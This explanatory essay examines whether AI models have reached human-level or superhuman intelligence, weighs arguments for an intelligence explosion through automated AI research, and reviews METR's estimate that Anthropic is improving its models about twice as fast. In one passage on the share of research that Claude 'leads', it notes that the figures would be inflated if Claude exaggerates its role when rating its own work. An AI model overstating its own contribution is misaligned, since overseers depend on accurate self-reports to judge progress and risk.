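In *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) argued that human-level intelligence is already here. They think a general intelligence needs enough breadth and depth, but not perfection or mastery of every field, since no human would meet that standard. Their test is closest to comparing a model's average ability with one person's, because it allows particular gaps. Joshua Achiam, a researcher known for his work at OpenAI, goes further, claiming that superhuman intelligence is here. His claim is easiest to defend if one compares a model's breadth with one person's, as with Humanity's Last Exam. It is false under the weakest-ability rule and under parity in every occupation.

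Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he thinks people will later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. The best evidence for this at the launch was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. But ARC Prize said the result didn't prove AGI, because the benchmark's games are closed worlds with fixed rules. The office tests are more relevant than the games to the standard in OpenAI's own Charter, and Astra failed more than half of the workflows on AutomationBench.

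In 2025 Mollick used the term "jagged AGI" for models that are superhuman at enough things to change how people work and live, but that fail at others, so a person still needs expertise to know where to rely on them. The term describes the evidence of late 2026 well, but it can't settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether a contract's AGI clause has taken effect.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed in September that Astra is AGI. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with many others, and has long held that a general intelligence must be about as reliable and resourceful as a person. Someone with that view gives more weight to wrong answers to elementary questions than to a proof of a famous theorem, because the errors show what users have to expect from a model rather than the best it can do.

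In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (geohot, 2026), the programmer George Hotz makes a narrower claim than the title suggests. He reports that GPT-6.2 Astra often writes better short pieces of code than he would, and that a Gemini model outperforms him at writing GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Another model, directing several others, built him a server that worked better than one he could have made in limited time. These comparisons cover one unusually good programmer and three kinds of programming. Hotz had expected this generation of techniques to level off at a mediocre standard, and he now calls that view dumb.

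Chen and Marcus could agree on every score in this section and still reach different verdicts. Chen and his colleagues ask whether a model's gaps are worse than those people forgive in each other, while Marcus asks whether people can depend on the model.

### A bar that no person meets

Nobody could pass a test that required parity in every occupation. A good surgeon can't also interpret at the United Nations and audit a bank, but people don't conclude that she lacks general intelligence. The weakest-ability rule is even harder to defend as a test of intelligence. A blind lawyer would score close to zero on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, and it would be absurd to call her unintelligent for that reason.

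Memory loss provides a closer parallel to the models. In 1953 surgeons removed part of the brain of Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy, and he could no longer form new lasting memories of events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he couldn't hold an ordinary job and needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. He was a normal adult if judged by the average of his abilities but severely disabled if judged by the work he could do, so whether he was at the human level depends on the purpose of the question.

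Defenders of the stricter rules can reply that people cover for one another. The surgeon doesn't need to interpret because someone else does, so her limits don't leave a gap in what a society of specialists can do. If people's gaps were independent, a group would very rarely share one. For example, five people who each answer 80% of questions correctly would almost never all miss the same question. Ten copies of one model all have the same gaps, so they can't cover for one another. Real people's gaps also overlap, which makes the contrast less extreme, but models' gaps overlap a great deal. Even models from different companies mostly failed the visual questions for the same reasons.

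People can also learn. No one can do every job, but most adults could probably have learned any one of many jobs, and employers rely on that ability when they hire beginners. An employer can give a model instructions and notes, but can't teach it to see depth in a photograph.

The reply is convincing if the question is whether AI could operate without people. A company run entirely by AI will stop if it needs a task done that no model can do, however well models do everything else. The right comparison is then with people pooled together, and "every task" is a reasonable bar as long as it means every task the company needs. The same bar is unfair when comparing a model with one person, because it requires the model to do alone what people manage only as a group.

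A group of AI systems can also combine different models. On RoboDojo, the best specialised robot models were better than Astra at precise movements but couldn't handle tasks that depended on the meaning of words or numbers. A system in which Astra decided what to do and a specialised model moved the hand might do better than either alone, as two people with different training do. It isn't known how many of the models' gaps such combinations would close. They wouldn't close a gap that every available system shares, and most systems seem to share the trouble with depth.

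## The argument for a fast transition under each meaning

A company run entirely by AI could also do AI research, and some people argue that this would take AI from roughly human level to far beyond all people within months or a few years. In the best-known version of the argument, a single paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, called the result an "intelligence explosion".

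The argument's three premises are that a machine better than people at every intellectual task is also better at designing machines, that better designs come quickly, and that nothing slows the process down as it repeats. Only the first premise follows from Good's definition. A better design might still take ten years to build, or each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

### Effort and resistance

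The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to support the other premises in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a post written for a reading group on the book, gives his basic equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort / resistance.

Resistance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom calls it "recalcitrance" and calls the effort applied "optimization power". If people do all the work at a constant rate and resistance stays the same, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If the AI does the work instead, effort grows with its intelligence, so intelligence grows exponentially. But if resistance also doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel out and intelligence again rises by the same amount each year.

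Bostrom expected effort to improve AI to rise when AI reached the human level, because human-level AI would attract more investment. Effort would rise faster after the "crossover", the point beyond which the system's own actions drive most of its improvement. He thought resistance to improvement might fall at the same time. Finding a single missing insight might make everything else work, a developer could buy much more hardware, and an AI that had learned to read could quickly read the whole internet. He concluded that the transition would likely take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades.

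The equation treats intelligence as a single number, which is hard to justify for models that can prove theorems but misjudge whether a car will fit into a parking space. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by MIRI, the research institute where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, argues that Bostrom's conclusion does not depend on such a number and that the equation is only a toy model. It also raises the harder question of whether an AI that kept getting better at programming would improve its other abilities too or leave them far behind.

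*Superintelligence 6* finds a different weakness in the argument. Extra effort before the crossover leads to an explosion only if the crossover is close, and it may not be. Suppose Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, and Google makes searching 10% faster. This saves about 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only about 0.05% faster. More money doesn't always help much either. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but several measures of progress continued in almost straight lines.

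A commenter on the same post asked why an AI would reach the human level before it had read the internet. The question was a good one, because language models were trained on much of the public web while they were still poor at most tasks. Developers were also already buying all the hardware they could afford. Two of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a sudden fall in resistance therefore mostly no longer apply, though the missing insight he describes could still cause one.

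### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom also described three ways an intelligence could exceed ours, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. Electronic components can work about ten million times faster than neurons, so the difference could be very large. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that divide the work. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do work that chimpanzees cannot.

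Making one worker faster has different effects from adding more workers. A person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once might find it only slightly sooner than one. Groups do better on work they can split up, especially if the members know different things. Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, since a fast enough engineer could design a mind of higher quality.

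Language models are already fast, and developers can run as many copies as their computers allow. But the history of science gives some reason to doubt that numbers alone would cause a fast transition. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* compared four lists of major advances with the number of scientists, and found that advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He had not published the analysis. He attributed the fall to a limit on how many results the scientific community can take in, but others disagreed and thought earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Under either explanation, a thousand times as many researchers would produce much less than a thousand times as much progress.

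Quality is the hardest of the three to establish. If Alessandro Maria Masullo's draft holds up, even the Riemann proof will count only as an example of speed.

### Which comparison the argument needs

Good's machine has to beat the best person in every field, but a loop of AI improving AI could start with only the abilities that go into AI research.

| What "superhuman" means | Models in late 2026 | What follows |
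|---|---|---|
| Better than average adults at many written tasks | Reached | Very little, because average adults can't improve a language model |
| Broader than any one person | Reached | Useful help for AI researchers |
| Better than the best AI researchers at all of AI research | Not shown | The loop can start, even if models can't load a dishwasher |
| Better than the best person at every intellectual task | Not reached | Good's argument applies as he stated it |
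| Better than all people working together | Not reached | AI could carry on without any human contribution |

The conditions of the comparison, including cost, also matter here. A developer gains little from using a model that can do all of a researcher's work if the model costs hundreds of times as much as the researcher.

People draw opposite conclusions from the breadth of ability that models already have. Some conclude that a gradual transition is more likely, because models have crossed part of the threshold without an explosion. Models took over some tasks, then others, and each time people found more work that still needed a person. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is also consistent with this view, since a doubling is a large change but hardly an explosion. Others conclude that models lack one essential ability and will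 far surpass people as soon as they gain it.

The lack of an intelligence explosion so far is weak evidence against Good's argument, because he never claimed that broad knowledge would cause one. It is stronger evidence against the idea that a system becomes superhuman at everything at about the same time. According to Understanding AI, Bostrom's book describes an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware. The actual proof came from a model that needed a mathematician to point it in the right direction.

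### The width of the human range

How quickly AI passes from an ordinary person's level to the best person's level also depends on how far apart those levels are. Yudkowsky argued in *My Childhood Role Model* that the distance is tiny. He drew a long scale of intelligence on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end, with the two humans almost in the same place. In everyday life, those two seem to be at opposite ends of the scale, but he pointed out that they have the same brain parts and that a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. On this view, AI will spend a long time below the human range and then pass through it very quickly.

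The evidence from games mostly suggests a slow transition. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports that chess programs took about forty years to rise from a rating of 1300 to the world champion's level. Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range, and draughts programs took about forty to get from challenging a respectable amateur to beating one of the best players ever. Programs can cover the last part of the range much faster. According to *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Go programs took six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion.

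Language models went from the average person's level to the expert level faster than the game programs did, taking about three years on the technical benchmarks that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab examined. That is still slower than the hours or weeks that Yudkowsky once expected a sudden rise to take. He has since conceded that he was wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming as smart as the village idiot to seeming as smart as Einstein.

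The similarity of human brains is not strong evidence for a narrow range of human ability. AI Impacts points out that breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Two people's brains could likewise differ by a few harmful mutations, even though an engineer would need decades to get a machine from the less able person's level to the other's.

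The games do not rule out a fast transition, because people made all of those improvements. If AI takes over that work, progress could speed up at any point on Yudkowsky's line. His claim about how much room there is above Einstein could also be right, even though he was wrong about how long it would take to get there.

### One missing ability

Suppose that useful work requires five abilities and that a worker's output equals the weakest of them. A person has 1 in each, so their output is 1. A model has 5 in four of the abilities and 0.2 in the fifth, so its output is 0.2. If its developer then raises the fifth ability to 5, its output rises 25-fold, from 0.2 to 5. The model goes from far below a person to far above one without spending any time at the human level.

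Unevenness therefore delays the change and then makes it steeper. While the fifth ability stays at 0.2, improving the other four has no effect on output. Those improvements all take effect together once the fifth ability catches up, and more of them build up the longer that takes.

The size of the jump depends on the rule for combining abilities, just as the verdict on whether a model is superhuman overall does.

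| Rule | Output before | Output after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest ability | 0.2 | 5 | 25 times |
| Geometric mean | 2.6 | 5 | 1.9 times |
| Average | 4.04 | 5 | 1.24 times |

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together. It lets strengths make up for weaknesses, but less easily than the average does. Anyone who expects a sudden jump relies on something close to the weakest-ability rule. That rule is reasonable for a job that one mistake would ruin, but less so for research, where a brilliant idea can make up for a lot of clumsy work.

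People can also supply the missing ability. If someone with a 1 in the fifth ability works with the model, the pair produces an output of 1 even under the weakest-ability rule. The developer's improvement then raises output from 1 to 5, which is still a large change but only a fifth of the original one. Under the rule, the pair would be no better than the person alone before the improvement. But models already make programmers and mathematicians more productive, which suggests that the rule is too strict for their work.

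The argument also works only if the model has a single gap. If the model were at 1.2 in another ability, fixing the worst one would raise output only to 1.2. Current models have trouble with long-term memory and some kinds of judgement, both of which matter in AI research. They also have trouble perceiving depth in pictures and grasping objects, but these abilities hardly matter for that work.

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, says the main gap is continual learning, a kind of memory that would let models get better at a job by doing it. Models could do parts of the work on his podcast fairly well, but he still hired a person because a model could not learn his preferences over months. He expects a huge jump in models' value when developers solve this problem. Copies of one model could then learn thousands of different jobs and combine what they had learned,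 which no human workforce can do. Patel thinks this could quickly produce something like a superintelligence even if developers found no better algorithms.

In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) predicts that continual learning will arrive gradually, much as the ability to learn from examples in a prompt did, which makes the jump look less sudden. A developer would release a weak form of it, others would copy and improve it, and reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. In the example with five abilities, the fifth would then rise slowly. If it doubled every year from 0.2, the model would pass the human level after about two years and four months and reach 5 after a little over four and a half years. The transition would still be fast, but people would have warning.

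Patel also doubts that developers believe a human-like learner is close, because they spend heavily on teaching models particular skills in advance, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. A system that could learn these skills on the job would make much of that spending pointless. A developer could reasonably reply that it needs products to sell in the meantime. thezvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less worried and argues that models could transform the world without learning as humans do. The notes and manuals that models now write for themselves give this view some support, because they do part of what continual learning would do without changing the model's parameters.

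### Bottlenecks

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, believes that faster thinking would not speed up progress much, because slower processes would soon limit it. A drug company can design a molecule in an afternoon and still need years to find out whether it helps patients live longer.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the share of the work that AI speeds up, and let *k* be how many times faster it makes that share. If the whole job used to take one year, the part done by AI now takes *s*/*k* years and the rest still takes 1 − *s*. The overall speed-up is therefore

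1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component will improve a whole machine.

| Share of work sped up | Overall speed-up if AI is 12 times faster | If AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.75 | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 20 |
| 100% | 12 | No limit |

If AI does half of the work, making the AI infinitely fast would at most double the overall pace. A speed superintelligence with components ten million times faster than neurons would speed up a project at most fivefold if a fifth of the work still had to wait for people, factories or experiments.

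But the table also supports the argument from a missing ability. If AI is 12 times faster, increasing its share of the work from 80% to 100% raises the overall speed-up from 3.75 to 12. If AI is much faster than that, automating the last few percent adds more speed than automating everything before them. People who expect slow progress and people who expect a jump can therefore agree that the slowest part of the work limits the pace, while disagreeing about whether AI will soon take over that part.

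The formula's main weakness is that it assumes the division of work stays the same. A good researcher who has to wait for experiments runs fewer and chooses them better, and an AI system could do the same. The share 1 − *s* could therefore shrink even if AI does none of the slow work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply the bottleneck argument to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors at first because owners merely used them to replace steam engines. The large gains came decades later, when owners redesigned buildings and jobs around the motors. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous have extra reasons to adopt AI slowly.

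This is a strong argument about when AI will change most people's work, and the gap between models' exam results and their office work supports it. It is less convincing as an argument that AI itself will improve slowly, because a developer can use a new model the day it finishes training, without a regulator's approval or a customer's agreement.

### Automating only AI research

Forecasters who expect a fast transition usually start their forecasts inside such a company. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes four milestones, each of which compares AI with people in a different way. The last column of the table shows how much they expect AI to speed up the development of better algorithms.

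| Milestone | What the AI can do | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding that a leading AI company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the mental work of the best human AI researcher | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far better than the best human researcher's | 250 times |
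| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task far better than the best person | 2,000 times |

They estimated that the whole sequence would take about a year. The superhuman coder doesn't need medical knowledge or the ability to understand a photograph, so a model could reach this milestone and still have trouble with everyday tasks. But the argument depends on a strict definition of "superhuman". A model that writes most of a company's code but can't do the hardest tenth of its engineers' work is not a superhuman coder in this sense.

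The scenario allows for bottlenecks, at least at first. Its superhuman coder works 30 times as fast as the best engineer, but progress is only 5 times as fast. Amdahl's formula gives this result if coding makes up about 83% of the work. To get from 5 to 25 times, AI has to take over nearly all of the rest, including deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results. The later multipliers are much more speculative than the first, because nobody has seen a researcher far better than the best human.

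Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve, used a less dramatic starting point in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the economy's mental work, weighted by value, to AI that could do all of it. His median was about three years. AI would do more of the work every year, with no sudden jump, but the transition would still be fast by any ordinary standard. Evidence that the transition will be gradual therefore doesn't necessarily show that it will be slow.

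AI companies are also limited by the computing power they need for experiments. If each promising idea needs a two-week training run and the company's chips are all in use, a thousand new ideas an hour won't help much. AI could get more out of the chips by testing ideas on smaller models or stopping bad runs earlier. Probably the most important disagreement about automated AI research is whether such efficiency gains can keep up with the growing number of ideas.

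### When the loop sustains itself

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to explain what determines whether a process sustains its own growth. In a reactor, splitting an atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Here *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

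The output grew that slowly only because some of the neutrons arrived late. With the same *k* of 1.0006 but no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. So two processes with the same return per round can run at very different speeds if one has shorter rounds. An AI system that improves its own harness might finish a round in hours. One that has to train a new model needs months, and one that depends on a new chip factory needs years.

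Yudkowsky also describes how the loop could fail. If an AI's work *w* on its own design improves it only by log(*w*), because each gain is exponentially harder than the last, then *w* = 1,000 produces a gain of about 6.908. Adding that gain to the work and repeating the step produces 6.915, and after that the gain barely changes. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle". He thinks it unlikely, partly because human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each large increase in intelligence, but he warns that this argument is greatly oversimplified.

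In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson replace *k* with a quantity that researchers can estimate. This quantity, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing power. If AI does all the research and its research output is proportional to the efficiency of its software, each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>(1/*r*) − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. The doublings therefore speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

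The table shows how long ten doublings, an improvement of about a thousand times, would take if the first one took six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 100% | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 71% | 1.7 years |

Eth and Davidson think that *r* is more likely than not to be above 1, but the data are too poor for any confidence. Small differences in *r* matter, since the time at 0.8 is four times the time at 1.2. The value could also fall as researchers use up the easy improvements. A self-sustaining loop isn't necessarily an explosion in Good's sense, because even at 1.2 the first two doublings would together take almost a year.

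The calculation leaves out experiments, hardware and the time needed to train each new model. Eth and Davidson expect training time to slow the process without stopping it. Their loop also requires AI that can do all of AI research. Until such AI exists, humans do part of the work, and they don't speed up when the software improves.

### From the Riemann hypothesis to better AI

After the Riemann proof, many people concluded that the loop was about to begin. As Kahn describes the reasoning, a system that can prove the hypothesis can probably also make large improvements to how AI models are built and trained. Understanding AI considers this possible, because the two kinds of work look similar, but adds that nobody knows. Yudkowsky compared the announcement to a private company saying it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. But by his own account of the Chicago reactor, what happens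 next depends on *k*, which the proof does not measure.

Models often have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. The inference would therefore be good for a person, but for a model it needs support from what AI research involves.

Some AI research resembles mathematics in that the results are easy to check. A researcher who wants to know whether a new design predicts text better can train a small model and measure its loss, which gives a clear answer with little compute. Models can therefore try thousands of small changes and keep the ones that work, much as Claude could keep the steps that Lean accepted. Writing faster code for chips is similar, because a program can measure the speed and check the output. In these parts of the work, the proof is a good reason to expect more from AI.

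But loss does not show which tasks a model will be able to do, and some changes that help small models do nothing for large ones. Someone also has to decide what a new model should be good at and how to test whether it is. No tool can check those decisions the way Lean checks proofs, and METR's staff examined evaluations designed by AI and found none of them useful.

Mathematics is also unusual in needing almost no experiments. Its *s* in Amdahl's formula is therefore close to 1, and faster thinking speeds up nearly all of the work. If experiments take up half of the time in AI research, the same model could at most double the pace of that research unless it also reduced the number of experiments needed.

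Levent Alpöge chose the approach, so the proof is also better evidence for what a gifted researcher can do with a model than for a loop that runs without people. But AI companies employ many gifted researchers, so such partnerships could still speed up their work.

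## How much AI speeds up AI research so far

Outsiders can see when an AI company releases a model, but not how fast it improves its unreleased models. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR, the non-profit group that measures time horizons, access to its internal records. METR published its findings on November 5th in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if software or another model can grade the result.

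### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12th to October 29th, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. thezvi quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents.

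The data included models that Anthropic had not released. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. METR knew when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put released and unreleased models on one timeline. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

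METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

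| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

If the main estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. But the confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

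The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. An index of this kind has no natural unit, so someone has to decide how much harder one task is than another. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19, mostly by solving harder tasks. If those tasks are only half as far apart in difficulty as the index assumes, the 19 points shrink to 9.5 and the acceleration disappears. Most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well, so no one can tell from the data which is right.

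Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. The other is that competitors tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Only the first is a reason to lower the estimate of 1.9.

The benchmarks are also weak evidence about work that is hard to grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledged the acceleration might not extend from well-specified tasks to "messy" ones. Anthropic's models have also come close to the maximum score on more and more of these benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

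### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. On the main estimate, Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate. AI would then add 0.72 times the old rate and everything else 0.18, so without the additional help from AI, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

The 80% is a subjective judgement that METR called substantially uncertain. METR was confident only that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one employee named hiring as probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

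A faster pace of AI progress doesn't by itself show that AI is doing more of the research, because progress has sped up before for a different reason. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

METR's comparison is also with an earlier period, when Anthropic's staff already had some help from Claude. Anthropic's August Risk Report instead compared the company's research with what it would be without AI. The public version said that AI had made the work significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga (2026) reported at the time. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading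 indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. This is consistent with the public wording, though few readers would have guessed a number so close to two.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety rules set thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

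So far, AI has contributed to AI research mostly by assisting people. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that some experiments used to seem not worth a day or two of programming, but that people now test far more ideas with AI's help. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. However, researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions might come soon.

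### Employees who feel twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure than METR. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated how much faster AI made their own work. In October, the average for the most capable internal model was about 12 times, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, writing about a survey of its own, METR (2026) had already warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The same month, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse response options.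 Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

It isn't clear what "12 times" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* precisely defines an earlier claim of four times. AI makes a company's staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to give up the AI and instead have every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful in April. Someone who answers a poll with an emoji is probably thinking of the tasks where the model helped most.

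The amount of code written is a more objective measure, though not a much better one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each wrote eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He uses standard economic models and assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

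The benefit of producing eight times as much code depends on whether coding can replace other work. Suppose coding is a third of a researcher's job and becomes eight times as fast. If the other two thirds take as long as before, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.4. But a researcher might now test an idea with a quick experiment instead of spending a week working out whether it is sound. If coding and the rest of the job can replace each other to the degree a geometric mean assumes, her output doubles (8<sup>1/3</sup> = 2).

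Employees could therefore be right that they do some tasks 12 times as fast, even if the company improves its models only twice as fast. Researchers who set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so the figures will be too high if Claude tends to exaggerate its role.

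The share of work that AI leads is also different from the overall speed-up. If Claude led 26% of the work and did it instantly, while everything else took as long as before, the bottleneck formula would give an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times. METR's figures imply a larger effect, which fits what researchers told METR, that AI mostly assists people.

Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads, which is doubtful if people hand over the clearest tasks first.

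In September OpenAI similarly said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set OpenAI's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

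### Two studies that their judges rejected

The companies' figures describe AI working alongside people who can correct it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested whether agents could carry out whole studies. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers.

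The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting studies. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, and the original authors may have preferred studies that resembled their own. Anthropic has also released stronger models since. Even so, in this trial the agents could build and run what a study needed, but people who knew the question well did not accept the resulting research. A measure of code or completed tasks would not separate these two abilities.

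### A higher level or a faster rate

Ramez Naam, who also criticised METR's time horizons, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that the level of AI ability had risen but the rate of progress had not. The two are easy to confuse over a short period. If an index normally gains 10 points a year, a one-time jump of 9 points and a permanent rise in the rate to 19 points a year would both produce a 19-point gain in the first year.

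| | Gain after one year | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| One jump, old rate | 19 | 29 |
| New rate | 19 | 38 |

After a year, both look like progress at 1.9 times the old rate. Telling them apart requires scores from models that come after the jump.

The jump came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic might have used more computing power for this model than its earlier trend would predict. If so, progress in later models could slow again as computing power returned to the trend. The essay also suggested that Anthropic might have optimised its models for its internal benchmarks, which would make their scores too high.

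METR's November figures partly resolve this. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its scores for models that came after Mythos Preview also made a lasting change in the rate look more plausible than a single jump. thezvi concedes that the public models alone still leave room to argue for a single jump and an unchanged rate, but thinks the internal models rule this out. Including the internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the report Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5.

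Naam's view is harder to defend for Anthropic than it was in September, but METR has not ruled it out. An acceleration of 1.1, the bottom of METR's wider range, would be close to what Naam described, and outsiders cannot check the scores that are the strongest evidence against him. METR also studied only one company, while Naam was writing about AI progress in general.

Tom Cunningham, who has written for METR about AI that speeds up its own development, raised a different objection in September. He and his colleagues argued that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. In a self-sustaining loop, a company's pace of progress would keep rising, whereas giving all its researchers a good assistant might just double that pace once.

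We can't tell these possibilities apart from METR's estimate, because it is an average over a year. A steady rate of 1.9 gives the same average as 1.5 in the first half and 2.3 in the second. The steady rate would be a single gain, while the rising rate might be the start of an explosion. So Cunningham and his colleagues could still be right even if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before.

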